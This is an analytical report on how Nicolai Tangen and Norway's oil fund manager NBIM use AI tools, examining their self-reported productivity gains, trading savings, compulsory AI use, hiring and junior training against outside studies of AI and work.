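# Nicolai Tangen on how AI will change jobs, skills and knowledge work

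## Tangen's organisation and the work AI does there

Nicolai Tangen is the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the arm of Norway's central bank that invests the country's oil and gas wealth. He took the job in 2020 after a career in hedge funds that included running his own in London. Karlsson (2026), in *Han leder Norges stenrige oliefond*, cites a newspaper estimate that his personal fortune is about 6 billion kroner. Since at least 2023, Tangen has argued that AI will make office staff far more productive, that people who refuse to use it will lose out to people who do, and that employers should use it to grow and should not set targets for job cuts.

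The money belongs to the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the oil fund. It was worth 21,268 billion kroner, or about $2 trillion, at the end of 2025. According to *Key figures* from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the fund held shares in 7,201 companies and owned on average 1.5% of the world's listed companies. The Ministry of Finance sets the overall strategy and a benchmark index, a list of shares and bonds against which it judges results. NBIM's staff of about 700, in Oslo, London, New York and Singapore, invest the money and stay close to that index. The fund's size makes it easy to get meetings with companies. NBIM has more than 3,000 a year, and Tangen regularly hears from other chief executives.

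Tangen also has an interest in employers adopting AI. NBIM is a customer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His endorsement appears on the page where Anthropic sells Claude to banks and insurers, and Anthropic's *Partner Series* advertises a webinar in which NBIM staff present their experience alongside Anthropic's head of financial services. The fund's investments give it a much bigger interest. In an opening statement to the Norwegian parliament's finance committee in May, Tangen (2026) said that the fund had earned 1,614 billion kroner in five years from the seven largest US technology companies. If employers everywhere took his advice and bought more AI, the fund would probably profit.

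That is a reason to check his numbers, but it isn't evidence that he slants them, and he has hardly been promoting the shares. Digi.no (2026) reported that in August 2026 he told an audience at Arendal, where Norway holds its annual political gathering, to prepare for a steep fall in the fund's value. He recalled that shares lost 80% in the crash that began in 1929, and said that a drop in the big AI companies would hit the fund very hard.

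### Five tasks

NBIM wants to know early if a company it owns is heading for a scandal or a broken supply chain. Tangen (2025) told the same committee that staff used to need days to get an overview of press coverage of companies' conduct. Software now gathers articles in more than 16 languages and sorts them in 10 minutes. A newer system, which NBIM's engineers nicknamed the "bad apples project", is an AI agent, meaning that it uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps by itself. In *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026), the NBIM engineer Oscar Hjelde describes how the agent searches government filings, local media and vendor data for about 7,000 companies and flags possible risks. Human analysts then investigate, and people in the risk department sell down the holdings that worry them. Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest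 Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* confirms that language models now screen every company in the portfolio. Presumably nobody did much of this work before, because a staff of 700 is too small to read the local papers of 68 countries.

In August 2023 NBIM started a pilot project with a model that predicts which shares it will have to trade heavily. Companies continuously enter and leave the index the fund follows, and NBIM must also invest incoming dividends and oil revenue. Tangen put the total at around 800 billion kroner for 2024. A buyer that large pushes up the price of whatever it buys. If its traders can predict which shares will join the index, they can spread the order over time or look for someone willing to sell a large block, and avoid competing with every other index investor on the same day. Tangen's argument for using a model was that the job needs more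 data than people can analyse well.

NBIM's portfolio managers hold roughly 3,200 company meetings a year, and Hjelde said that they typically spend three hours preparing for each. That is about 9,600 hours a year if one manager prepares for each meeting. The Company Meeting Assistant and Simulation tool now drafts the agenda from investment papers, notes of past meetings and recent news, which saves only part of that time. The managers still go to the meetings and judge what they hear.

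Legal casework is the least detailed of the listed uses of AI. Tangen told parliament that legal staff "process cases more quickly", but did not elaborate or say how long a case used to take. *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions but with humans in control* (Reuters, 2026) mentions that employees use AI to simulate a contract negotiation, which a lawyer might do to rehearse before negotiating with a person. Lawyers still appear to decide how a case should end.

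The oddest use of AI is to assess the portfolio managers themselves. Thomas Larsen, who leads NBIM's work with outside managers, described it at a symposium covered in *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*. A scoring system looks for habits in a manager's past trades. It checks whether they make money when betting against the crowd, whether they trade before or after companies report earnings, and whether they buy shares that are already rising. Managers with good timing are advised to "swing bigger", and those whose trades tend to lose money get the opposite advice. The manager still decides on each trade. Larsen showed the results to ten outside managers, and all of them asked for two hours with the team that had built the system. Because NBIM has connected Claude to daily trading data going back to 1998, he can also give it a snapshot of one portfolio and see what every comparable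 portfolio did at the time. He said that much of what he now asks of AI is what portfolio managers asked of him when he was a new analyst.

### Why people still make the investment decisions

NBIM officials explained the fund's use of AI at a public seminar on 24 March 2026, which Reuters reported the same day. Stian Kirkeberg, the head of machine learning and AI, said that about half the employees now code their own tools with Claude, mostly to gather information for decisions they make themselves. The tools still make errors, so NBIM does not yet let them make decisions. Kirkeberg told Reuters he expects that sooner or later NBIM will trust an agent with some of the decisions, and people will only monitor what it does.

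Tangen gave a different reason. He said that some investment firms have automated their decisions, but that NBIM is under less pressure to follow them because it is a long-term investor, not a high-frequency trader. The one exception is the timing of trades, where AI helps determine whether to trade now or wait.

The two reasons fit together well. A mistaken flag in the news screening takes up about an hour of an analyst's time, while a mistaken sale by one of the world's largest shareholders costs real money, and an investor who holds shares for years gains almost nothing by deciding in seconds. But the arrangement limits how much time AI can save, because somebody has to check what it produces. Routine work will be automated first. European Pensions' *NBIM 'all-in on AI' as it publishes updated strategy* reports that, in its strategy for 2026 to 2028, NBIM aims to halve manual processes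 and expects "digital colleagues" to handle routine tasks.

### The productivity figures

In June 2023 Tangen wanted productivity to improve by 10% over the next 12 months, according to an interview covered by Thier (2023) in *The CEO who manages one of the world's biggest sovereign wealth funds*. By May 2025, employees had put their average gain at 15% in internal surveys, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Norway Wealth Fund is freezing hiring to focus on AI use*. That August, at Arendal, Tangen said that the goal was now 20% and that he hoped NBIM would be almost 50% more effective in two years, according to *Attacking on all sides*. (Two consecutive years of 20% growth compound to 44%, which may explain the "almost 50".) In May 2026 he told parliament that the latest internal survey showed a gain of over 20%, so NBIM had reached its target.

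It is unclear how the 15% and 20% figures relate. If staff measured both against their work before AI, the gain rose by only about five points in a year when the models improved a great deal, and 50% by August 2027 looks far off. If the 20% came on top of the 15%, the total would be 38%. The first reading seems better, because Tangen's wording in May 2026 suggests a single total of a little over 20%.

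More importantly, the figures are employees' own estimates. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) acknowledges this in the review of its 2023–2025 strategy, which cites "self-reported efficiency gains exceeding 20 percent". Birgitte Bryne, its chief technology and operating officer, defended the practice at Arendal, saying it is very important feedback to have people quantify for themselves what has helped them and what has not. NBIM also monitors which tools people use. All this is a sensible way to decide which tools to keep, but a much weaker way to measure output, because employees have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. They also know that their chief executive hopes to hear of large gains, which may bias their answers.

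Taken at face value, what would 20% amount to? NBIM has 680 employees. If each produces 20% more than before, the extra output equals the work of 136 more people at the old rate:

680 × 0.20 = 136

Anthropic's *Transform financial services with Claude* quotes another version of the claim, in which Tangen estimates productivity gains of about 20%, "equivalent to 213,000 hours". People often take this as hours saved per year, though the quotation gives no period. Dividing 213,000 hours by 136 people gives about 1,566 hours each, which is close to a working year after holidays. So the 213,000 hours are almost certainly the same 20% multiplied by the total hours that NBIM's staff work in a year. They are not a second piece of evidence, because the figure could be calculated without measuring how much time anyone saved.

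The figure also overstates the hours saved. If staff can produce 120 units in the time that 100 used to take, they could do their old work in five-sixths of the time, which would free about 177,000 hours. The higher figure is the time the additional output would have taken at the old pace.

The quotation also doesn't match the figures from the months around it. FinTech Global's *Anthropic unveils Claude's new finance-focused platform* (2025) carried it in July, when Anthropic launched the product. In it, Tangen said that NBIM had already achieved about 20%, but the surveys had shown 15% two months earlier, and a month later he described 20% as a goal. There may have been a newer estimate that summer, or someone may have rounded up for the launch. Either way, the statement to parliament is the better source.

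As a rough check, all the preparation for company meetings comes to 9,600 hours, so even if AI did all of it, that would be less than 5% of the 213,000 hours. If the 20% gain is real, most of it must come from many small uses across the organisation, such as the little programs that half the staff now write for themselves. That is plausible, but gains of this kind are the hardest to verify from outside.

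### Trading costs

NBIM estimates its trading savings in money, rather than by asking people how they feel about their work. Tangen told parliament that NBIM had cut the fund's trading costs by 30%, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025. NBIM's strategy review gives the same percentage but estimates the saving at 5.8 billion kroner. Neither source explains the difference.

Tangen called AI "a significant component" among several measures behind the lower costs. The review describes the other measures in more detail. NBIM reorganised its equity trading teams in 2023, worked to trade less, made more use of block trades (large private deals that disturb the market price less) and built closer relations with brokers. Market conditions also improved, which would have lowered costs even without these measures.

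The closest thing to a separate figure for AI's savings is from May 2025, when Tangen said that the pilot project, which used AI "among other things", had saved several hundred million kroner. By August he put the savings at close to $100 million, about a billion kroner, out of an expected $400 million a year. Both figures are much smaller than the 4.8 billion, and both include savings from more than AI. In March 2026 Tangen told Reuters that NBIM had invested "millions of crowns" in AI and got back benefits "in the billions", without giving figures or a timeframe. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier numbers unless the savings grew quickly afterwards or he was attributing most of the fall in trading costs to AI.

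NBIM's other figures don't help much in judging whether its AI tools work. Its internal management costs fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hundredths of a percent of the fund's value between 2022 and 2025, but the fund grew by about 70%, so costs rose in kroner. Headcount rose too. The fund's return trailed its benchmark in each of the three years, chiefly because of real estate, where AI is hardly to blame. NBIM's own stock-picking, which better-prepared meetings and corrected biases ought to improve, lowered the fund's return by 0.02 percentage points a year relative to the index. Three years of returns are far too noisy to show whether the tools worked.

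### How far to trust people's own estimates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, directly tested whether workers can tell how much AI speeds them up, though only with programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal probability. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

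These people were wrong about the direction of the effect, even though they knew the work very well and had just done it. The gain they thought they had made was about the same size as the one NBIM's employees report.

The trial does not show that AI slows NBIM down, and Becker and colleagues warn against that sort of reading. Their developers were experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards, where early-2025 AI could add little. Earlier research they cite tends to find that less experienced workers gain more. Many NBIM employees use AI for things they are not expert in, like a portfolio manager who writes code, and one would expect larger gains there. The trial does still suggest that NBIM's estimate is unreliable.

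The slowdown itself has not held up. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results in February. Among ten of the original developers, tasks now took 18% less time with AI; among 47 new recruits, 4% less. Both margins of error are wide enough to include no effect at all. But METR thinks that the true gain was probably larger, for a rather funny reason: developers had become so attached to AI that they avoided the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which are likely to be the very tasks where AI helps most. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have helped.)

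Workers' estimates of their gains from AI have risen much faster than measured gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR put the question. NBIM's 20% looks modest by comparison. METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

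So some gain at NBIM is likely by now, and 20% would not be surprising, but the surveys can't show whether it is 5%, 20% or 40%. METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity, about the staff as a whole. It also recommends asking about value rather than speed, because people with a fast new tool tend to do more of whatever the tool is good at, whether or not it matters much. For example, if "days" means two working days, NBIM's news screening, which gives an overview in 10 minutes, is nearly a hundred times faster. But its value depends on how often it leads an analyst to sell, in time, a bad holding that NBIM would otherwise have kept, and none of Tangen's figures measures that.

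## Why Tangen says workers who refuse AI will fall behind

Tangen believes that AI's productivity gains are large enough to decide who keeps a job. At Arendal in August 2025, he said that NBIM was not adopting AI to save money or fire people, but that staff who don't use it will in the long run "lose their jobs to the other person who uses AI", as *Attacking on all sides* reported. He made the same point that November in an interview for Feedforward Member Podcast's *AI Madness* (2025). He said he avoids telling employees that AI will take their jobs, because he doesn't want to sound threatening, and instead tells them that people who use AI will.

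Tangen argues that AI makes the people who use it much more efficient, and that employers notice and give them the promotions and the interesting work. Anyone who keeps refusing to use it eventually loses their job to a colleague or an applicant who gets more done. This could happen even if AI can't do the whole job and the number of jobs stays the same, so the claim is more modest than a forecast of mass unemployment. The argument still fails if the gains are small, or if employers can't see them or don't act on them.

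### The rule at NBIM

Tangen has also made AI use a condition of getting ahead at NBIM. "It isn't voluntary to use AI or not," he told Bloomberg in May 2025, in an interview quoted in Novyny.LIVE's *How Norway has changed the financial world with AI*. He added that people who don't use it will never get a promotion or a job at NBIM. Argaam's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO* (2025) summarises the interview the same way. According to *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*, Thomas Larsen, the portfolio manager who described NBIM's trade-scoring system, recalled Tangen telling everyone at a staff meeting to "get on board or find a new place to work".

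This rule would make the forecast come true inside NBIM even if AI had no effect on anyone's output. NBIM would still promote the users, pass over the refusers and turn away applicants who wanted nothing to do with AI, because Tangen had decided that it should. The rule is therefore not evidence that the forecast is right. Testing whether people who refuse AI lose their jobs through competition requires looking at employers without such a rule.

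Hardly anyone at NBIM still refuses to use AI. Tangen estimated that 10–20% of employees resisted at first, and said they needed AI most. By November 2025 everyone was using Claude and, he said, nobody had left because of the policy. Since all employees now use AI, the difference that counts must be how well they use it. Tangen said that about a quarter of staff had moved early and that NBIM was giving another half more advanced training. He admitted that he didn't really know what the last quarter were doing.

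His language has since become harsher. In March 2026 he told kode24, a Norwegian news site for software developers, that anyone who refuses to use AI is "basically tjukk i huet", or thick in the head. *Nicolai Tangen vinner lederpris* (Stokke, 2026) reports that the remark got him shortlisted for an anti-prize from the youth organisation Humanistisk Ungdom. He lost to the municipality of Asker, which had made an AI blunder. In November the IT company Atea named him digitalisation leader of the year.

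### Which skills he thinks count

Most of what Tangen asks of staff is easy to learn. In the 2023 interview that Thier covered, he called ChatGPT "very democratic software" from which even "an idiot like me" could get value, because "you basically just talk to the machine". He advised older people without experience to get help from younger colleagues, and thought AI had partly reversed the value of seniority. He wanted people to use AI every day, in plain language, for whatever they were working on.

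He has since come to value people who build their own tools. Many of them use Cursor, a program for writing software in which AI can produce most of the code. By November 2025 about half the staff were using it, though Tangen doesn't use it himself. He was proud of this and contrasted it with Morgan Stanley, where he said about 20% of staff are developers. But the software may be less democratic than he first thought, because he had also noticed that people with a technical background learn faster and are better at developing new things, perhaps because they know how to split a process into steps.

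In his statement to parliament in May, published as *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (Tangen, 2026), Tangen said that all 680 employees used AI daily and that more than half wrote code with it. A year earlier, more than 300 of roughly 670 employees, about 45%, were already using AI to write code. Unless "more than half" means much more than half, the share has grown little, and most of the people who wanted to build tools had started by the spring of 2025.

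Tangen says that companies which wait to adopt AI will never catch up, and Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that he once called firms that fail to adopt it "complete morons". This warning is in tension with his claim that AI is easy to use. If a person can get value from AI just by talking to it, someone who refuses today could change their mind next year and presumably catch up on the basics within weeks. Learning to build tools, or learning which tasks AI tends to get wrong, would take longer. The warning therefore makes more sense for workers who keep refusing AI than for those who start late.

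### Can an employer see the difference?

Tangen asked on the podcast whether promotions will go to the people who produce twice as much or to the others. The answer would be obvious if AI doubled output, but NBIM's own surveys put the average gain at 15–20%. Colleagues in the same office can easily differ by more than 20% in ability or effort, so a manager would struggle to tell how much of the difference came from AI.

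NBIM would also struggle to measure it. When the podcast's host asked how he could be confident in his figures, Tangen said that European privacy law is so strict that "you can't measure anything". That is an exaggeration, because the trade-scoring system does measure some work, but there is nothing similar for lawyers or risk analysts. His deputy, Trond Grande, has since told the newspaper Minerva that the 20% figure is not very scientific and "more an ambition", according to Stokke.

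NBIM can measure how much its employees use Claude, but its managers have to guess how much more those people get done. The guess is easy for a few tasks, such as the news screening. For most office work it is hard, so an employer who wants to reward the gains from AI will end up rewarding its use.

### Who gains most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace, followed 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The staged rollout made it possible to compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. The study counted how many customer issues each agent resolved per hour instead of relying on anyone's own estimate. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

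The effect varied widely between agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found a 34% gain for novices and almost none for experts. They suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had the least to learn from it.

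This supports Tangen much more for beginners than for experts. Other novices would soon be doing a third more work than a novice who refused the assistant. But if an expert resolves three issues an hour and a novice resolves two, AI would raise the novice to about 2.7. That closes two-thirds of the gap, but the expert is still ahead without using AI.

Experts may have a different problem. If novices earn much less and now do nearly as much, employers might prefer to hire them. Using the assistant would hardly protect experts, since they gained so little from it. In that case, a worker could follow Tangen's advice and still lose out. The study doesn't show whether employers behave this way. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026) quotes a passage in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on wages, the demand for labour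 or the skills of new recruits. They thought that firms might hire more novices, or might look for AI that replaces the workers.

I expect AI to narrow the gaps between workers in routine work and widen them in work that people design for themselves. Support agents answer similar questions all day, so an AI assistant can give a beginner roughly what a good colleague would have written. But NBIM has no model answers for a tool a portfolio manager might want to build. The gains there depend on having a good idea and being able to break it into steps, and Tangen has observed that the technical people pull ahead.

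### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI users were pulling ahead, their pay should be rising faster than that of non-users. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark by linking surveys about chatbots to official records of each person's pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including accounting, law, journalism and software development, and compared how pay changed for users and similar non-users after the launch of ChatGPT.

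Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no difference in pay or hours in any of the occupations. Users saved only 3% of their time on average, about an hour in a normal Danish working week, and little of that gain reached their wages. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) revised the analysis in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, using a survey of 25,000 workers and pay records up to December 2024. They ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large gains. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

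The researchers also checked whether employers were replacing workers who refused to use chatbots with workers who used them. This would be expected to cause unusual turnover at workplaces that encourage chatbots, but they found nothing unusual in how many people those workplaces employed or in who joined and left.

One finding gives Tangen's claim some support. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, and those who did tended to move to better-paid occupations. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but this doesn't show whether they did better than non-users who also changed occupation. Chatbot users may also have moved more often because people who are keen to try new tools are more willing to change jobs.

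This is the most direct test of the forecast so far, and it counts against the idea that refusing AI had already put workers behind by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence about the long run, which Tangen was talking about. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were far less capable than the tools NBIM's staff use now, and many of the Danish non-users probably just hadn't tried one yet. Research that compares whole occupations can't settle the question, because it doesn't show which workers use AI. Its results also conflict. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings in occupations more exposed to AI and little effect on unemployment, but cites other work that links exposure to lower employment.

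### Reasons to refuse, or to use less

The most common reason for avoiding AI is that it makes mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported that AI made too many errors for companies to simply plug it into their processes. Tangen replies that a person has to check the work and make sure it is outstanding, and that nobody may excuse a bad report by saying AI wrote it. NBIM also has at least two people check all code, and keeps confidential information out of the models. This is a good answer to someone who refuses AI altogether, but a weaker one to an expert who would spend longer checking a draft than writing one. The slight fall in quality among the best support agents suggests that such experts exist.

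Others worry that they will lose skills they no longer practise, including the ones they need to catch AI's mistakes. Tangen answers that AI takes away repetitive and boring tasks and leaves more time for higher-level thinking. That assumes people learn nothing from the boring tasks, which Larsen doubts is true of new analysts. The customer-support research is a better answer to the worry. *Generative AI at Work* found that the assistant helped agents learn and improved their English. But an assistant that shows a beginner how a good agent would reply is rather different from one that writes the whole report.

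The objection most relevant to NBIM is that compulsion leads people to use AI for show. Employees who know that their employer can see their Claude usage and little else can look productive by using it more. Tangen noticed that usage went up after each compulsory training session, and took this as a sign that the training worked. It may have been, but usage would also have gone up if employees only wanted to avoid being bothered. Compulsion can also make work less pleasant. Stokke links to a kode24 survey in which half of developers were no happier at work with AI, and many complained of greater pressure and of being made to use it.

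Tangen replies that the people who need training most would never volunteer, and that about 10% will hate anything compulsory, however sensible it is. He also promises not to use AI for layoffs. In April 2026 he told Reuters that people "don't particularly want to make themselves unemployed", and so have no reason to help an employer who only wants to cut costs. The promise also supports his warning, because workers would have much less reason to fear refusing AI if learning it put their own jobs at risk.

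The Danish surveys offer some support for pushing workers to use AI, though not for threatening them. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbot and trained staff, 93% of workers had tried one, compared with about 40% where the employer did nothing. Users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also reported saving more time, doing better work and enjoying their jobs more. But even with all three measures, only 28% of workers used chatbots daily in late 2024, whereas everyone at NBIM does. Better models must explain part of that difference, and the rule about promotion probably explains some of the rest, but nobody has measured the value of the extra use.

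## Hiring, headcount and junior roles

In May 2025, Tangen told parliament that NBIM had expanded its workforce and did not expect it to grow further. He said the fund would now focus on using technology to become more efficient. This became "freezing hiring" in the headline of Rogelberg's article the same day.

That overstates what he said, because an employer that keeps its headcount level still has to replace the people who leave. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) reported annual turnover of about 4% to 7% between 2023 and 2025. With 680 employees, that is 27 to 48 vacancies a year. NBIM has also kept recruiting. It advertised a job in its AI team in January 2026 and another vacancy on the Norwegian state's job site in April.

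CIO's *Due to AI, Norway's $1.8T Pension Giant Needs No More Employees* reported that NBIM had shed more than a third of its workforce in 2024, but the workforce had grown by 22 people. The article's 2023 headcount was 425 too high, possibly because it covered the whole central bank.

| Date | Employees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 572 | |
| End of 2023 | 654 | +82 |
| End of 2024 | 676 | +22 |
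| End of 2025 | 678 | +2 |
| May 2026 | 680 | +2 |

In March 2026 Tangen said he expected headcount to stay at around 700, according to Cyprus Mail. NBIM has 678 employees of its own and 22 in companies it wholly owns, which makes 700 in total, so his figure doesn't mean he plans to hire another 20 people.

Headcount would probably have levelled off even without AI. Growth had already slowed to 3% in 2024, and part of the earlier increase came from one-off changes. NBIM took its HR and communications staff back from the rest of the central bank, and it hired its own developers so that it could rely less on consultants.

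AI could be a better explanation for why headcount has stayed level while the fund keeps growing. If the 20% productivity gain is real, it adds more capacity than the 106 people NBIM added between 2022 and 2025, so Tangen could do without another expansion of that size. It is impossible to know whether he would otherwise have wanted one. Tangen told parliament in May 2026 that the gain had not come from replacing people with machines.

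### From administration to investment

Who does what can change a lot even when headcount stays level. In the same March interview, Tangen said that AI would shift jobs from "back-end" administration to "front-end" investment. In an investment firm, the back office settles trades, keeps records and checks payments, while the front office chooses and buys investments. NBIM's *Strategy 28*, the plan for 2026 to 2028, gives a similar reason for aiming to halve manual processes, which is to give people more time to generate returns. A spokeswoman quoted in IPE's *Norway SWF aims to halve manual processes through AI use* called AI a "force multiplier" for employees, not a replacement.

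This would reverse NBIM's recent hiring. The expansion after 2022 went mainly to operations, IT security and risk management, which are mostly outside the front office. Much of the easy automation is already done. Computers handle 98% of NBIM's transactions from start to finish, and that share rose by only 0.4 percentage points in three years. The remaining manual work is presumably the cases that are hard to automate, along with the reports and checks around a trade. Language models may handle these better than older software did.

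NBIM could make the shift without dismissing anyone. At its usual turnover, between 80 and 140 posts will fall vacant over the three years of the strategy, and it can close an administrative post when someone leaves and open an investment post instead. But this doesn't move existing administrative staff into investment jobs, and someone who has spent ten years settling trades is not an obvious candidate to pick shares. In the strategy, NBIM promises training and moves between teams, but it also wants managers to "continuously assess role fit for their people", which sounds less reassuring for staff. Tangen gave no figure for how many people he expects to change jobs.

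The clearest example of AI affecting recruitment is in climate work. Bloomberg Law published *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* in October 2025, after NBIM had set out its climate plan for the period to 2030. Tangen told Bloomberg that AI had become "a real game-changer" for this work. One use is to "extract signals from company dialogues", which presumably means finding what companies have told NBIM about their climate plans. NBIM raised climate with 987 companies between 2023 and 2025, so there is a lot to search. In the past, NBIM would have needed more analysts to do more of this work.

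Even if nobody on the climate staff loses a job, this hurts the analyst NBIM would otherwise have hired, who will never find out. Tangen's promise not to use AI for layoffs doesn't help that person, and people looking for a first job are especially likely to miss out this way.

### Two views of junior staff

In 2023 Tangen sounded optimistic about young workers. He thought they could teach their elders now that AI had turned the value of seniority "upside down a bit". Thier was less sure that the young knew so much, and cited a Dell survey in which over half of Generation Z workers described their digital skills as very basic or non-existent.

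Thomas Larsen, the portfolio manager who now gives AI the tasks he used to do as an analyst, was much more worried when he spoke at Stanford in 2025. With AI, he can get an answer at two in the morning or from an airport in Singapore, without waiting for an analyst to wake up. But *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge* also quotes him as saying "I am at risk of destroying my own pipeline of talent".

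The two men are talking about different kinds of knowledge. Tangen meant knowing how to use the tool, where young people had a head start in 2023. That advantage has probably shrunk now that everyone at NBIM uses AI daily. Larsen meant knowing how to invest, which takes years to learn. A junior analyst who compares two portfolios for a senior colleague gets slightly better at the job, but if AI makes the comparison, the colleague gets the answer and no analyst gets the practice. Junior analysts also make mistakes while somebody is there to catch them, and Larsen worried that the next decision-makers won't have that "luxury".

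It would be hard for individual managers to fix this. Larsen's team has seven portfolio managers to follow 110 outside managers, and each of the seven can spend up to a quarter of the year travelling. They benefit from AI today, while the shortage of experienced investors would appear in perhaps ten years and affect all of NBIM. So NBIM would have to decide centrally to hire more juniors than it needs and let them do some work that AI could do faster. It could instead recruit experienced people from other firms, but only while those firms keep training them.

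### The graduate programme

NBIM still hires beginners, and it expanded its graduate programme between 2023 and 2025. Graduate applications rose from 664 in 2022 to 1,142 in 2024, and applications for summer internships rose from 888 to 4,347. In 2025 it chose 40 interns from more than 4,300 applicants, or fewer than one in a hundred.

The work graduates do has changed. Under the older design, they did three rotations in different parts of NBIM, including time abroad. NBIM's *Personal and professional development opportunities*, which shows the graduates of 2025, does not mention AI. In it, a former graduate in equities recalls that the most exciting part was sitting in on meetings with the top management of companies the fund owns.

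NBIM's *Graduate programme* describes a year in which graduates spend the first nine months on AI projects with the AI team, on subjects from trading to compliance. They also help build NBIM's AI systems and support colleagues who are learning to use them, much as Tangen had imagined in 2023. They spend the last three months in a business area, such as risk or investment, and continue their careers there. The selection includes an AI case study, and NBIM most wants enthusiasm for AI and a sincere interest in finance. The case study is presumably also a way to enforce Tangen's rule on AI use when hiring.

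This partly answers Larsen. It gives beginners a useful role that experienced staff can't easily fill, and anyone who builds a tool for analysing companies has to learn what a good analysis looks like. The graduates also get training in finance, a mentor and regular feedback. But they spend the nine months building tools rather than doing an analyst's work, and could become very good at that without learning to judge an investment. Much will depend on what happens after the first year, when they join teams whose senior members can already ask Claude for most of what they need.

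It will also depend on how they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software developers, who completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They had not completed the tasks significantly faster. Those who let the assistant do the work learned least, while those who asked it to explain things or checked that they understood its code did much better.

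The trial was short and tested only programming, so it can't show what happens to a financial analyst over several years. But it supports Larsen's worry that people can finish a task with AI and learn little from it. It also suggests that NBIM could reduce the problem by having juniors attempt an analysis first and then use AI to criticise it. *Strategy 28* includes plans for learning programmes in which AI gives employees immediate feedback, which is closer to this approach than to handing the task to AI.

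### Who gets into the AI team

The team that will train the graduates had ten members in October 2026, all men. Tangen called this "kleint", or awkward, and said it had been very difficult to find skilled women for the team. Of the 119 people who applied for the post NBIM advertised in January 2026, 104 were men, 12 were women and three did not state their sex, according to Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026).

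So few women applied that this alone could explain the result. If one in ten candidates for every post had been a woman, and NBIM had ignored sex when choosing, a team of ten would have had no women about a third of the time. If women had made up 35% of candidates, their share of NBIM's staff, it would have happened about one time in 75. The calculation assumes that the other posts attracted a similar mix of candidates, which may be wrong.

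It also leaves open why so few women apply. In *Oda-sjef kritisk til kvinnemangel i Oljefondets KI-team*, Rognsvåg (2026) interviewed Kine Dahl, who runs Oda, a network for women in technology with almost 13,000 members. Dahl thought Tangen's explanation was too simple. In her experience, women often don't apply unless someone encourages them or they can picture themselves in the team, and a team of ten men makes that harder. She credited Tangen with raising the overall share of women at NBIM from 25% to 35%, and offered to help him find candidates.

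The subject came up because Tangen had shown a picture of the team during a talk at NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics in Bergen. He told the students, most of whom were men, that the gender balance was the only thing about the team that was not quite perfect. The audience laughed, and he moved on. Rognsvåg's account of the talk includes no forecast of the students' job prospects, and Tangen does not appear to have made a direct prediction about junior hiring anywhere else.

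Timmermans (2025), a researcher at NHH, wrote in *When AI changes entry level jobs* that employers still very much wanted the school's graduates, but that AI, or senior staff using it, increasingly did the data collection and basic analysis from which new graduates used to learn. He did not think this necessarily meant fewer jobs overall. He wanted universities to give students more of the experience of a first job during their degrees, through internships and projects with companies, and employers to help create new routes into work, including graduate programmes.

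### Young workers outside NBIM

Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono examined whether AI is making it harder for beginners to get office jobs in Norway, using records of every employer and employee from 2015 to March 2025. They compared people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work with those in occupations where it can do little. If AI were displacing beginners, the first group should have fallen behind the second after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

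Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* reports that researchers found no solid evidence of AI displacing young job seekers with any of three methods. Young people in occupations exposed to AI did slightly worse, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Norway is a good place to look for an effect because 35% of its workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. Iacono still thought it was too early to tell what would happen.

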